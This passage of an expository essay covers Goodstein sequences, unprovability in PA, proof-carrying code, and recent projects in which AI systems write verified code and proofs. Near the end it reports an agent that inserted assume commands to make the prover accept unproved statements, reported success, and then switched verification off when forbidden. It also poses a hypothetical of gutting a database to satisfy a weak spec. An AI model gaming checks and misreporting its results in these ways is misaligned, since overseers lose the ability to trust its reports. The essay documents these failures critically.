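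### Goodstein sequences

The best-known example, the Goodstein sequence, is older than the growth theorem. To build one, we write a number in base 2, as a sum of powers of 2, and do the same for the exponents and any exponents inside them. Then we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in base 3 in the same way, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and continue until we reach 0.

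Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0:

| Base | Number in that base | Value | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sequence for 4 goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, and so on, and it has 3·2^402,653,211 − 2 terms, counting the 4 and the final 0. This number is F₃(3) − 2, and we can see where F₃ comes from by following the digits. In base 3, the second term is 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. The last digit falls by 1 at each step until it is 0. The next step borrows from the digit to its left, and the last digit starts again at one less than the current base.

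These borrowings happen at bases 6, 12, 24 and so on, because the base doubles each time the last digit counts down to 0. The first borrowing from the squares comes at base 24, which is F₂(3). The second comes at base F₂(24), or 402,653,184. The sequence reaches 0 one step before base F₂(402,653,184), which equals F₃(3).

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof turns each term into an ordinal by replacing the base with ω, as in the last column of the table. Changing the base from 2 to 3 doesn't change the ordinal, because both become ω. Subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals decrease at every step even while the numbers grow. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, so the Goodstein sequence must end too.

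This proof uses the fact that decreasing sequences below ε₀ always end, which PA cannot prove in general. PA might still have had another proof, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A year later, E. A. Cichon found a short proof of their result based on growth. The length of the sequence starting from n grows so fast with n that we can compute F_ε₀ from it with a few elementary operations, so PA cannot prove that a program computing this length halts on every input.

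According to Rathjen, Goodstein nearly had such a result four decades earlier. In his original manuscript, Goodstein claimed that number theory could not prove his theorem. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that the theorem as stated let the bases increase in any way at all, and that PA cannot express statements about arbitrary infinite sequences. Goodstein removed the claim. Rathjen shows that Goodstein could have kept a version of it by restricting the theorem to bases that follow a simple computable rule, since Gentzen's work already implied that PA cannot prove the restricted theorem.

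Kirby and Paris also introduced the hydra game, in which the hydra is a finite branching tree with heads at the ends of its branches. On each turn Hercules cuts off one head, and the hydra grows a finite number of new ones according to a fixed rule. Hercules always wins eventually, whatever order he cuts the heads in, because each cut lowers an ordinal that measures the tree. PA cannot prove that he always wins.

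### How slow these programs are

Programmers usually consider exponential running time too slow for anything but small inputs. A program that tries every possible n-digit binary key needs up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is less than F₂(n). A running time of 2^(2ⁿ) is less than F₃(n) once n is at least 2. F₂ and F₃ are near the start of a series of functions, and PA can prove that programs computing these functions halt on every input, through F_ω and far beyond.

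PA can therefore prove that many hopelessly slow programs are total. A computer running a billion billion steps per second since the beginning of the universe would have completed a 36-digit number of steps. For n = 3, a program that takes F₃(n) steps would need a number of steps with more than 121 million digits, yet PA can easily prove that it halts.

The growth theorem also has consequences for functions whose outputs are small. If a program always finishes within F_α(n) steps, for some α below ε₀, then by the step-counting argument of the previous section there is a provably total program that computes the same function. This remains true if the original program exceeds the bound on finitely many inputs, because the new program can store the answers for those inputs in a table. So if a function has no provably total program, then for every α below ε₀, every program that computes the function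 takes more than F_α(n) steps on infinitely many inputs.

The Goodstein program steps through the Goodstein sequence starting at n and counts its terms. It finishes quickly on 0, 1, 2 and 3, but no physical computer could finish the run on 4 or any larger number. A customer who rejects the program because it has no PA proof of halting therefore loses only four answers, which could be stored in a table.

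A program can also be fast on every input a customer ever uses and still have no equivalent that PA can prove total. Suppose it returns 0 for every n below 10^100 and calculates the length of the Goodstein sequence for every other n. A customer might never use an input as large as 10^100. PA cannot prove that this program, or any other that gives the same answers on all inputs, is total. But the program would never finish in practice on the inputs that make the proof impossible.

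## Proof-carrying code and what its checker decides

Proof-carrying code began as a way for an operating system to run small programs written by strangers. These programs run fastest inside the kernel, the part of the system with unrestricted access to the machine, but a faulty program there can overwrite anything. Kernels therefore usually check such a program's operations while it runs, which slows it down. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) instead had the program's author supply a proof of safety, which the kernel checks once before the first run.

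### From code to condition to proof

The scheme has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It sets out what a program may do, what the receiver guarantees when the program starts (the precondition), and which axioms and rules a proof may use.
2. A generator turns the program into a formula, the verification condition. For each instruction that could break the policy, the generator writes down what must be true for the instruction to be safe.
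3. The producer proves this formula and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The receiver runs the generator on the code that arrived, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes the resulting formula. If it does, the receiver runs the program without further checks.

The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula to be proved usually changes too, and the old proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe.

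As an example, take a program that adds up n numbers stored at addresses a, a + 1, and so on up to a + n − 1:

```
        i := 0
        s := 0
loop:   if i ≥ n, return s
        s := s + memory[a + i]
        i := i + 1
        jump to loop
```

The policy lets the program read only the n addresses from a to a + n − 1. The precondition is "for every k, if 0 ≤ k and k < n, then address a + k is readable".

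The generator cannot simply follow the loop round, because it doesn't know n and would never finish. The producer therefore attaches an invariant, a statement that is true whenever the run reaches the top of the loop. Here 0 ≤ i is enough. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a textbook chapter, explains how the generator then needs to go through the loop only once, using symbols for the unknown values:

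| Point in the program | Value of i | The proof may assume | The proof must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival at the loop | 0 | the precondition | 0 ≤ 0 |
| Top of the loop, on any pass | i | 0 ≤ i | |
| After the test, if the loop continues | i | i < n | |
| Reading the memory | i | | a + i is readable |
| Return to the top | i + 1 | | 0 ≤ i + 1 |

Given the precondition, the verification condition is therefore:

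> 0 ≤ 0, and for every i, if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then a + i is readable and 0 ≤ i + 1.

The proof is short. Arithmetic shows that 0 ≤ 0 and that 0 ≤ i implies 0 ≤ i + 1. Substituting i for k in the precondition shows that a + i is readable. A formal proof writes out each of these steps as the application of a rule. Necula and Lee also had to account for the processor's arithmetic, in which results wrap around at 2⁶⁴. In their system, even x + y − y = x needs a proof that x fits in a register.

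Suppose the programmer had written "if i > n" in the test. The proof could then assume only i ≤ n, which allows i = n, and the precondition does not cover address a + n. The producer could not prove the condition, and should not be able to, because the program would read one address too many.

A producer cannot cheat by attaching a false invariant. The invariant i < n would imply that the read is safe, but the producer would have to prove that the invariant holds on first arrival, when i is 0, and the precondition doesn't guarantee that 0 < n. The proof must also show that each pass preserves the invariant, so the argument is an induction on the number of passes.

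If the programmer forgets the line "i := i + 1" and n is at least 1, the program reads the same address for ever. The checker would still accept it, because every read is allowed. Necula proves that a program with a valid verification condition keeps to the policy either for ever or until it returns, which is called partial correctness in Hoare's logic. A receiver who also wants the program to halt must add that to the policy, for example by requiring it to finish within a given number of instructions.

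### The packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that select the incoming network packets an application needs. They wrote four filters by hand in machine language for the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It also protected certain registers and allowed only forward jumps.

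| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and the program that checked them was about five pages long. A simple theorem prover found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. When it got stuck, the programmer usually had to give it another fact about arithmetic, such as "if r > 0, then r ≥ 0". Necula admits in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that he chose the arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly". A programmer could therefore fail to prove a safe program safe because the policy lacked an elementary axiom, even when the proof needed far less than the full strength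 of PA.

On a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network, the filters ran about ten times as fast as filters for the standard interpreter, which checks every memory access, and about 25% faster than machine code with inserted checks. The time saved soon made up for the one-off time spent checking the proof. For the TCP filter, this took 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and 28,000 compared with inserted checks, or about 1 second and 28 seconds of traffic at the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second.

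The packet-filter policy guaranteed termination by allowing only forward jumps. Each instruction therefore runs at most once, so the longest filter must finish within 47 steps. The receiver can verify this by looking at the jumps, but the rule excludes every program with a loop.

Necula and Lee also tried a program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a packet's checksum. The routine and its proof took up 1,610 bytes, and checking took 3.6 milliseconds. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version, but Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

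A compiler can remove this obstacle for some policies. If the policy only requires that a program use each piece of data according to its type, the invariants mostly list the types of register values, which the compiler already knows. *Certifying* compilers output a proof with each program they translate. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former student of Necula's, contrasts them with *certified* compilers, whose designers prove once that every translation is correct.

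### A smaller trusted base

The receiver must trust the generator and the proof rules as well as the five-page checker. If the generator has a bug, the checker may accept a correct proof of the wrong formula. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that the generator in one later system, which handled Java programs, had 23,000 lines of code. According to Necula, that system also had about 150 proof rules. If one of these rules is wrong, a proof that follows them correctly can certify an unsafe program.

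Appel proposed removing the generator and the special rules from the trusted base. In foundational proof-carrying code, the receiver defines the machine itself in a general mathematical logic. A state consists of the contents of the registers and the memory, and the definition says which state follows which. For an instruction that reads memory, it includes the condition that the address is readable. A state that is about to make a forbidden read therefore has no next state, although the real processor would carry on. Safety then has a short definition:

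> A program is safe if, wherever it sits in memory, every state the machine can reach by running it has a next state.

The producer must prove this sentence directly. The proof may still use invariants and rules about types, but it must derive every rule from the definition of the machine and the axioms of the logic. An endless loop always has a next state, so it counts as safe here too.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues list what the receiver must still trust: the logic, the definition of safety and the proof checker. Defining a large part of the Sparc processor's instruction set took about 1,600 lines of logic. Appel estimated that the trusted components were about a tenth the size of those in earlier systems. Smaller trusted components meant much more work for the producer. By 2001 Appel's group at Princeton had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked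 proofs, and its treatment of data that a program can modify was still at an early stage.

### What a rejection means

The checker always halts and either accepts or rejects the proof. If it accepts the proof and the rules are sound, the program is safe. If it rejects the proof, the program may be unsafe, the proof may contain a mistake, or the program may be safe but its safety cannot be proved from the policy's axioms. The receiver cannot tell which, and refuses to run the program in all three cases.

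Incompleteness can therefore make the receiver reject a program that meets the policy, but it cannot make the checker accept one that violates it. If the policy only forbids certain actions, the receiver's axioms need only be consistent, not sound, because the safety claim has the form "for every starting state and every number of steps t, the program does not break the policy at step t". Partial correctness claims have the same purely "for every" form. A policy that also requires the program to halt on every input needs a halting-sound theory.

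On the Linux kernel mailing list in 1998, one programmer objected that, except in trivial cases, no proof could show that a C program stays within its arrays. Jamie (1998), in *Virtual Machines, JVM in kernel*, replied that some programs that use arrays are safe and that people can prove it. The summing loop above is an example. No method can prove every safe program safe, but a receiver only needs a proof for the program it receives.

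Receivers also reject safe programs for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorems. A verifier that must find its own argument for safety can fail even when a proof exists. Linux, for example, now lets users load small programs into the kernel through a system called eBPF, a descendant of the packet-filter interpreter. The programmer supplies no proof, and a verifier in the kernel analyses the code. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rex* that this verifier rejects safe programs, which they consider a significant problem for programmers.

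### Safe programs that PA cannot prove safe

A policy that does not require halting accepts endless loops, so it might seem to avoid the unprovable programs of the earlier sections. But a small change to the consistency watcher produces a program that is safe although PA cannot prove it:

```
on input n:
    for k = 0, 1, ..., n:
        if k is the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1,
            write to a forbidden address
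    return 0
```

Suppose the machine can store numbers of any size. PA proves that this program halts on every input, because the loop makes n + 1 passes and each check is finite. To prove the program safe, the producer must show that it never reaches the forbidden write, which amounts to proving PA's consistency statement. If PA is consistent, the program is safe, but PA cannot prove that the program is safe.

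The logic that Appel used is stronger than PA and can prove this program safe, but it cannot do so for some other safe programs. For any program p and input x, there is a program that simulates p on x and writes to a forbidden address if the simulation ends. That program is safe exactly when p never halts on x. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no consistent theory with checkable proofs can prove every true statement that p never halts on x, so every such theory fails to prove the safety of some safe programs.

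Safety is still easier to deal with than halting, because a program that breaks the policy does so at a particular step. Before each dangerous instruction, the producer can insert a test that stops the program if the instruction would break the policy. PA can then prove the new program safe, whether or not the original was safe. If the original was safe, the tests never stop the new program, so it gives the same answers as the original.

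In the modified watcher, the test would come just before the forbidden write. PA still could not prove that the program never reaches the test, but it could prove that the write never happens.

Every program that is safe under such a policy therefore has an equivalent that PA can prove safe, though the equivalent may run more slowly. Necula and Lee suggested inserting tests when a proof is hard to find, although their own filters never needed any. They also produced proofs for filters with inserted tests, and these proofs were about as large and as quick to check as those for the filters without them.

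Nothing similar works for halting. An endless run has no step at which a test could catch it, and the diagonal program has no provably total equivalent.

Inserted tests can enforce rules about more than memory access, but only if a program can detect a violation before it happens. Necula's example is a program that may read local files and send data over a network, but may not send anything after it has read a file. A test before each sending instruction only needs a record of whether the program has read a file. But *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* points out that monitoring a program from outside cannot show that it computes the right function, and usually cannot stop it from leaking secrets through the time it takes to run. A receiver who cares about these properties still needs proofs of them.

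### Proofs for the output of language models

Several researchers have adapted proof-carrying code to language models, which now write both code and proofs. In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) propose proof-carrying code completions, in which the model that completes a programmer's code must also show that the completion is safe. Their prototype uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

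The user chooses safety properties from a list, such as "no file path contains two dots in a row", and does not have to write a formula. All potentially dangerous operations, such as opening or writing a file, go through a fixed set of functions. The system attaches the chosen properties to these functions as preconditions, so the verifier accepts a call only if it can prove that they hold. If verification fails, the system sends the error messages back to the model, which gets up to five attempts.

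Kamran and colleagues tried this on one task with GPT-4 in August 2024. The model had to write a function that takes a file name and returns its full path inside the folder /home/user/documents/. Without the system, GPT-4 wrote a Python function that just joined the folder and the name. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a name such as ../../etc/passwd leads out of the intended folder, a common security weakness called path traversal. With the system, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny function that passed verification on the first attempt. This used about 3,350 tokens and cost about 11 cents.

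GPT-4 added preconditions to the Dafny function requiring that the file name contain no dangerous pattern. The function does not check the name for dots, so the caller must ensure that the preconditions hold. If the caller is also verified Dafny code, it will not pass verification without a proof that they do. If it is an ordinary program that passes on whatever a user types, nothing prevents the attack.

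Preconditions that contradict each other also make a proof worthless, because no call can satisfy them and any code then passes verification. Kamran and colleagues checked that their preconditions did not contradict each other. They translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand, a step that a complete system would have to automate. The user must also trust Dafny's verifier, which searches for much of the proof itself and is far larger than Necula and Lee's checker.

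Other proposals attach proofs to an AI system's actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate between an AI agent and its tools. For each tool call, the gate works out what the agent must prove to show that the call complies with a contract, and runs the call only if a checker accepts the proof. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), the agent supplies a short cryptographic certificate that its action follows a policy. The receiver can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data.

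*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of proof-carrying code to single answers. In this scheme, called proof-carrying output, an authority publishes a rule defining which answers are acceptable for a given input, and the AI system returns its answer with a proof that the answer complies. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer, proof, time and checker version in a ledger that nobody can alter later. An auditor can then establish what the user relied on. Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, checking an autonomous vehicle's compliance with rules and explaining recommendations.

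The rules must be decidable, meaning that a finite calculation settles whether a given answer complies. They may set a condition on every item on a tax return, but not on every whole number. Incompleteness therefore does not arise, because the record of the calculation proves that a compliant answer complies, just as the record of a halting run proves that the run halts. Such a proof covers one answer to one question, whereas a proof about a program covers its behaviour on every input. Avni and colleagues also leave open whether the published rule is correct and whether the input is genuine, so an answer with a valid proof can still be wrong.

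## Code and proofs written by AI systems

Proof-carrying code requires the producer to find the proof, which is the hard part. For most software, this has taken too much work. CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), needed eight times as many lines of proof as lines of compiler code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

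Language models have reduced this effort, since a model can write both the program and the proof. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people used to ask how to prove a given property and now ask what they still cannot prove. To judge whether the answer includes the programs from earlier sections that cannot be proved to halt, we need to know which properties AI systems have proved, whether halting was one of them, and what went wrong when a proof failed.

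### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a software library, such as one that unpacks archives. A testing tool runs it on huge numbers of varied inputs and records any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. Such tests find bugs but cannot cover every input, because the number of different files smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

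In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem turned fuzz tests into theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, each of which is a place where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property roughly as follows:

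> For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

An assertion is a check inside a program that stops it if a condition the programmer relied on is false. Nobody had to write down what each library should compute, because the fuzz test already defined what counted as a failure.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. As in Appel's foundational proof-carrying code, the theorems are about machine instructions, so a bug in the compiler cannot invalidate them. The instructions are for RISC-V, an open processor design. The machine model covers a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on Linux, with all its library code built into one file. The project took a few weeks.

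The proofs run to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, while Keles speaks of a billion. By OpenNET's figures, a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of 2005, took about 60,000 lines. A proof about machine code has to account for every instruction, so its length is a poor measure of how deep the argument is.

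Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where the original code had such a bug, the theorem was false and no sound system could prove it, so Claude could only prove the theorem for repaired code. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the specifications of the targets Claude could not prove.

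The same project included two proofs that go beyond the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses and decompresses data, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal account of how Python programs behave.

### Machine code for messaging and cryptography

A program can be free of crashes and still leak every secret it handles. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security guarantees for libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. Their system at Google DeepMind has three parts:

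- An agent writes specifications in the proof language Lean, with human guidance.
- A formal definition of the AArch64 processor design gives the effect of each machine instruction.
- A team of agents searches for proofs without human help. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it as a proof of the approved specification.

The guarantees cover the secrecy of the initial key exchange and the identity of the people talking. They also include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secret again after keys are stolen.

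The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people must trust. Even 26,000 lines are a lot to review, and far more than Appel's definition of the Sparc processor needed. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the team verified only a small test program for messages between two people, not all of libsignal.

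Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V programs built with musl, a compact version of the standard C library, but most people run the same libraries on desktop computers and servers with x86 or ARM processors and a larger C library, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about an x86 program built with glibc. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began the work in mid-September, using language models under expert guidance.

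The string comparison routine shows how much harder this setting is. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, the routine has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps. The version that glibc selected for Leip's processor has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps, and a proof must cover every path the jumps create. Leip's theorem covers a run from when Linux starts the program until it exits. It assumes a particular processor model, a Linux kernel that never refuses a memory request, and no interference from outside the program.

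Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library by maintainers of established ones. Language models wrote all its code in assembly language for six processor families. They also wrote Lean proofs that each routine computes what the specified algorithm computes and that its running time does not depend on secret data, which could otherwise leak to anyone who timed the routine. Because the proofs rule out wrong results, the maintainers let the models try any optimization.

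### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports what went wrong in more detail than these projects do. AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada that is designed for verification. The agents were GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, and the switch made no visible difference to the quality of the work.

SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, turns a program into proof obligations, formulas like the verification condition in the previous section. It passes them to solvers, which search for proofs automatically. If a solver fails, the agent gets an error message, often with a counterexample, and revises the code or its annotations. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

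Most of the software is guaranteed at least to be free of run-time errors: no arithmetic overflow, no access outside an array, and no use of a variable before it has a value. For some parts, GNATprove also established functional correctness, meaning that the code computes the results specified by a mathematical model.

| Software | Functional correctness | Lines of code | Proof obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
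| Cryptographic library | hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| Certificate authority | reading of certificates and web requests | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| Secure web connections (TLS) and chat client | none | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| VPN connections (IKEv2) | none | 6,700 | 2,039 |
| Remote login (SSH) | none | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map, written by a person | all of it | 1,800 | 5,039 |

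The last two rows show how much more functional correctness requires. The hash map, a structure for storing and looking up data, has nearly three obligations per line of code, while the SSH software has about one for every three lines.

The agents needed about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees for three of the projects together. One of these, an implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, took about 6 hours, whereas a junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Philipp estimates the saving at 20 to 40 times, but this rests on a single comparison.

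### Which of these proofs cover halting

Because an endless loop counts as safe, a proof of safety can leave open whether a program halts. The projects differ on this point.

| Work | Property | Does it include halting? |
|---|---|---|
| Leip | every run that reaches the main program ends in a specified way | yes, once the main program starts |
| Anthropic | normal exit on every input under 64 MB | yes, if "exits normally" is literal |
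| Verified Garbage | same results as the specified algorithm | yes, if the code must return those results |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | secrecy and authentication | not one of the main guarantees |
| Philipp | no run-time errors, some functional correctness | not one of the listed guarantees |

News reports leave it unclear whether the Anthropic theorems, which Rocq's kernel checked, include halting. EconoTimes writes that the programs exit normally. A program stuck in a loop does not exit, so this wording implies a theorem of the form "for every input there is a step at which the program has exited normally", which includes halting. OpenNET writes that no failures occur in the program. That could mean only "for every input and every number of steps t, the program has not failed by step t", which an endless loop satisfies.

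The difference matters in practice because an attacker can do real damage by sending a server a strange file that makes it hang. Fuzzing tools usually flag runs that take too long as well as crashes, so a theorem that left out halting would, in this respect, cover less than the test it replaced.

Leip's wording is clearer. The theorem rules out a run that reaches the main program and then loops forever, because that run would not end in the specified way. But under the theorem, a run can still crash or get stuck during the long glibc start-up sequence before the main program begins. For that stage, the theorem only limits what the process may do in the meantime, such as print output.

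When a Python program loops forever, a correct interpreter running it must also run forever, so halting on every input is the wrong property to prove for the Python interpreter. The correctness theorem for an interpreter of any language with unrestricted loops must allow for runs that never end.

Most of the other software halts for simple reasons. The common form of AES encryption puts each block of data through ten rounds, so its main loop can count down from ten. A decompressor has fewer unread bits left after each symbol it decodes. Both arguments use a whole number that shrinks, like the remainder in the division program, and PA can carry them out by ordinary induction, which is far weaker than induction up to the ordinal ε₀.

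In some verification languages, the programmer writes the shrinking quantity into the code. In Dafny, which Kamran and colleagues used for their prototype, the programmer does this with a *decreases* clause. For the division program, the clause would be "decreases r", and the verifier must show that r gets smaller on each pass and cannot go below 0.

Dafny finds some of these clauses by itself, and the programmer must supply the rest. Many programmers have no training in logic, so a tool called dafny-annotator uses a language model to suggest missing annotations, including decreases clauses and loop invariants. If the model proposes a quantity that does not always shrink, the verifier rejects the clause, so a wrong guess only wastes an attempt.

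### Why proofs failed

Philipp's agents sorted each obligation that GNATprove could not prove into one of five groups: a real bug, a missing contract, a loop invariant that was too weak, a missing statement of what some code leaves unchanged, or a limit of the prover. Only the last could involve incompleteness, and even a prover limit usually has a more ordinary explanation.

**The program is wrong.** This case includes the bugs that Claude found in the fuzz-tested libraries and the flaws in old versions of Signal. According to a press report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), AlphaProof Code found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it examined in a four-week project, but it identified the known flaws in older versions and showed that those versions could not be verified. A specific flaw that violates the guarantee shows this, whereas a failed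 search for a proof would not have.

**The annotations are too weak.** The summing loop of the previous section is safe, and the invariant 0 ≤ i is enough to prove it. If the producer leaves this invariant out, the proof can assume that i < n when the program reads address a + i, but not that i ≥ 0. The verifier then cannot rule out a value such as i = −5, so it cannot prove that the read is safe, even though the program has not changed and a proof exists.

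Philipp cites Marmaragan, an earlier system from 2025 that used language models to add such annotations to existing Ada programs. Its annotations let the prover discharge every open obligation for 50.7% of the programs in its benchmark. Philipp's agents had an easier task in one respect, because they wrote the code themselves and could choose data types and loops that suited the prover. They also kept a file of lessons from one project to the next.

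The automatic solvers in Philipp's project failed to prove two facts. One was about the position of bytes in ML-KEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was about a step in AES that swaps the rows and columns of a square of 64 bits. The agent proved both in Isabelle, an interactive proof assistant, where it could build the argument step by step and have the kernel check each step.

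Both facts can be proved, and the solvers failed because of how they search. The claim about the square of bits concerns 2⁶⁴ possible arrangements, so a finite calculation could settle it in principle, and PA proves any true statement of that kind.

Philipp briefly asked an agent to prove that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. The agent made no progress within hours, and this was the only attempt that Philipp abandoned. When a program fails verification, the error message points to a line of code, but no tool can measure whether an agent is getting closer to a proof of P ≠ NP. Nobody has shown that the usual axioms of mathematics settle the conjecture, so it remains logically possible that it can be neither proved nor disproved from them, though a failure after a few hours is no evidence of this.

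Proof attempts can end because time or money runs out. A full run of GNATprove on Philipp's collection takes hours, and the speed of the work depended more on the verifier than on the choice of model. News reports on the Anthropic project do not explain why some targets remained unproved.

The theorems about those targets cannot be true but unprovable if the machine model has finitely many states, as its fixed memory budget suggests. There are finitely many inputs under 64 MB, and on each of them the program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. If the theorem about a target is true, even PA can therefore prove it by going through all the cases. That proof would be far too long to write down, so the targets may still have had no proof that Claude could find.

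Incompleteness did not cause the difficulties in Philipp's collection either, because GNATprove and Isabelle eventually proved all 49,280 obligations. None of the failures in these projects came from a statement that the proof system could not prove. This is partly because of the programs people choose to verify. Compression, encryption and file formats call for programs that finish quickly and for simple reasons, and such programs would not contain a search for contradictions in PA unless someone added it deliberately.

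Philipp also says that when an agent could not prove some statements in the first version of ML-KEM, it inserted commands that made GNATprove assume them, and then reported success. In the terms of proof-carrying code, the producer had added its own axioms, and the right extra axiom makes anything provable. Philipp forbade this, and the agent then switched verification off for many parts of the code. That was harder to prohibit because some parts, such as those that handle network connections, legitimately need verification switched off.

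A strict receiver can close this loophole by fixing the axioms and the theorem before the agent begins. In AlphaProof Code, a proof must match the approved specification, so an agent cannot succeed by proving something easier. In Philipp's project, human reviewers had to catch the evasions.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

GNATprove had accepted every obligation in Philipp's collection, and the software still contained serious bugs.

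One error was in the SSH software, which lets people log in to remote computers. Both ends of a connection compute the encryption keys by putting several values through a hash function, and the standard fixes their order: a shared secret K, a value H, a letter X, then a session number. The agent's code put X before H. This caused no run-time error, so all the proof obligations were met. When the software connected to OpenSSH, the standard implementation, the opening exchange worked because it did not use the new keys, but the first encrypted message failed.

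In FrodoKEM, the agent's code packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code again passed every proof, as well as the official test examples for the smallest version. Only the examples for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Stronger axioms would not have helped in either case, because the proofs were correct but nobody had stated the property that the code violated. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right theorem. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions describe the real program or that the theorem expresses what people want from it.

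The second problem can arise even in a program of three lines. Hoare's division program should return a quotient q and a remainder r with x = r + y·q and r < y. Suppose the specification leaves out the condition r < y. The following program then meets it:

> set r to x and q to 0, and return them.

The equation holds, the program halts on every input, and PA proves both facts at once, but the program doesn't divide. Similarly, suppose a database's specification requires only that every request get a well-formed reply within a tenth of a second. An agent told to make the database faster could rewrite it to store no data, and the new version would still meet the specification.

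Conditions that nothing can satisfy are harder to spot. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark in which language models translate mathematical steps, some of them false, into Lean. One false step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible, and Lean can prove anything from an impossible premise, including 3^(x+2) = 51. Contradictory preconditions, which Kamran and colleagues checked for in their prototype, have the same effect on proofs about programs.

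The translation was grammatical and the theorem was true, so no checker would have rejected it. In the benchmark, every tested model with special training for such translation made similar silent changes. The models that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

Other figures that Tolmach and Klaus collect point the same way. They suggest that models are much better at producing formal statements that a computer accepts than statements that mean the right thing:

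| Task | Accepted by the computer | Faithful to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real distributed systems (SysMoBench) | nearly 100% | about 46% |
| Graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |

In the first task, language models had to describe existing software in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. When the benchmark's team asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, Claude returned little more than the textbook description of the method Etcd uses. The description passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd's own code.

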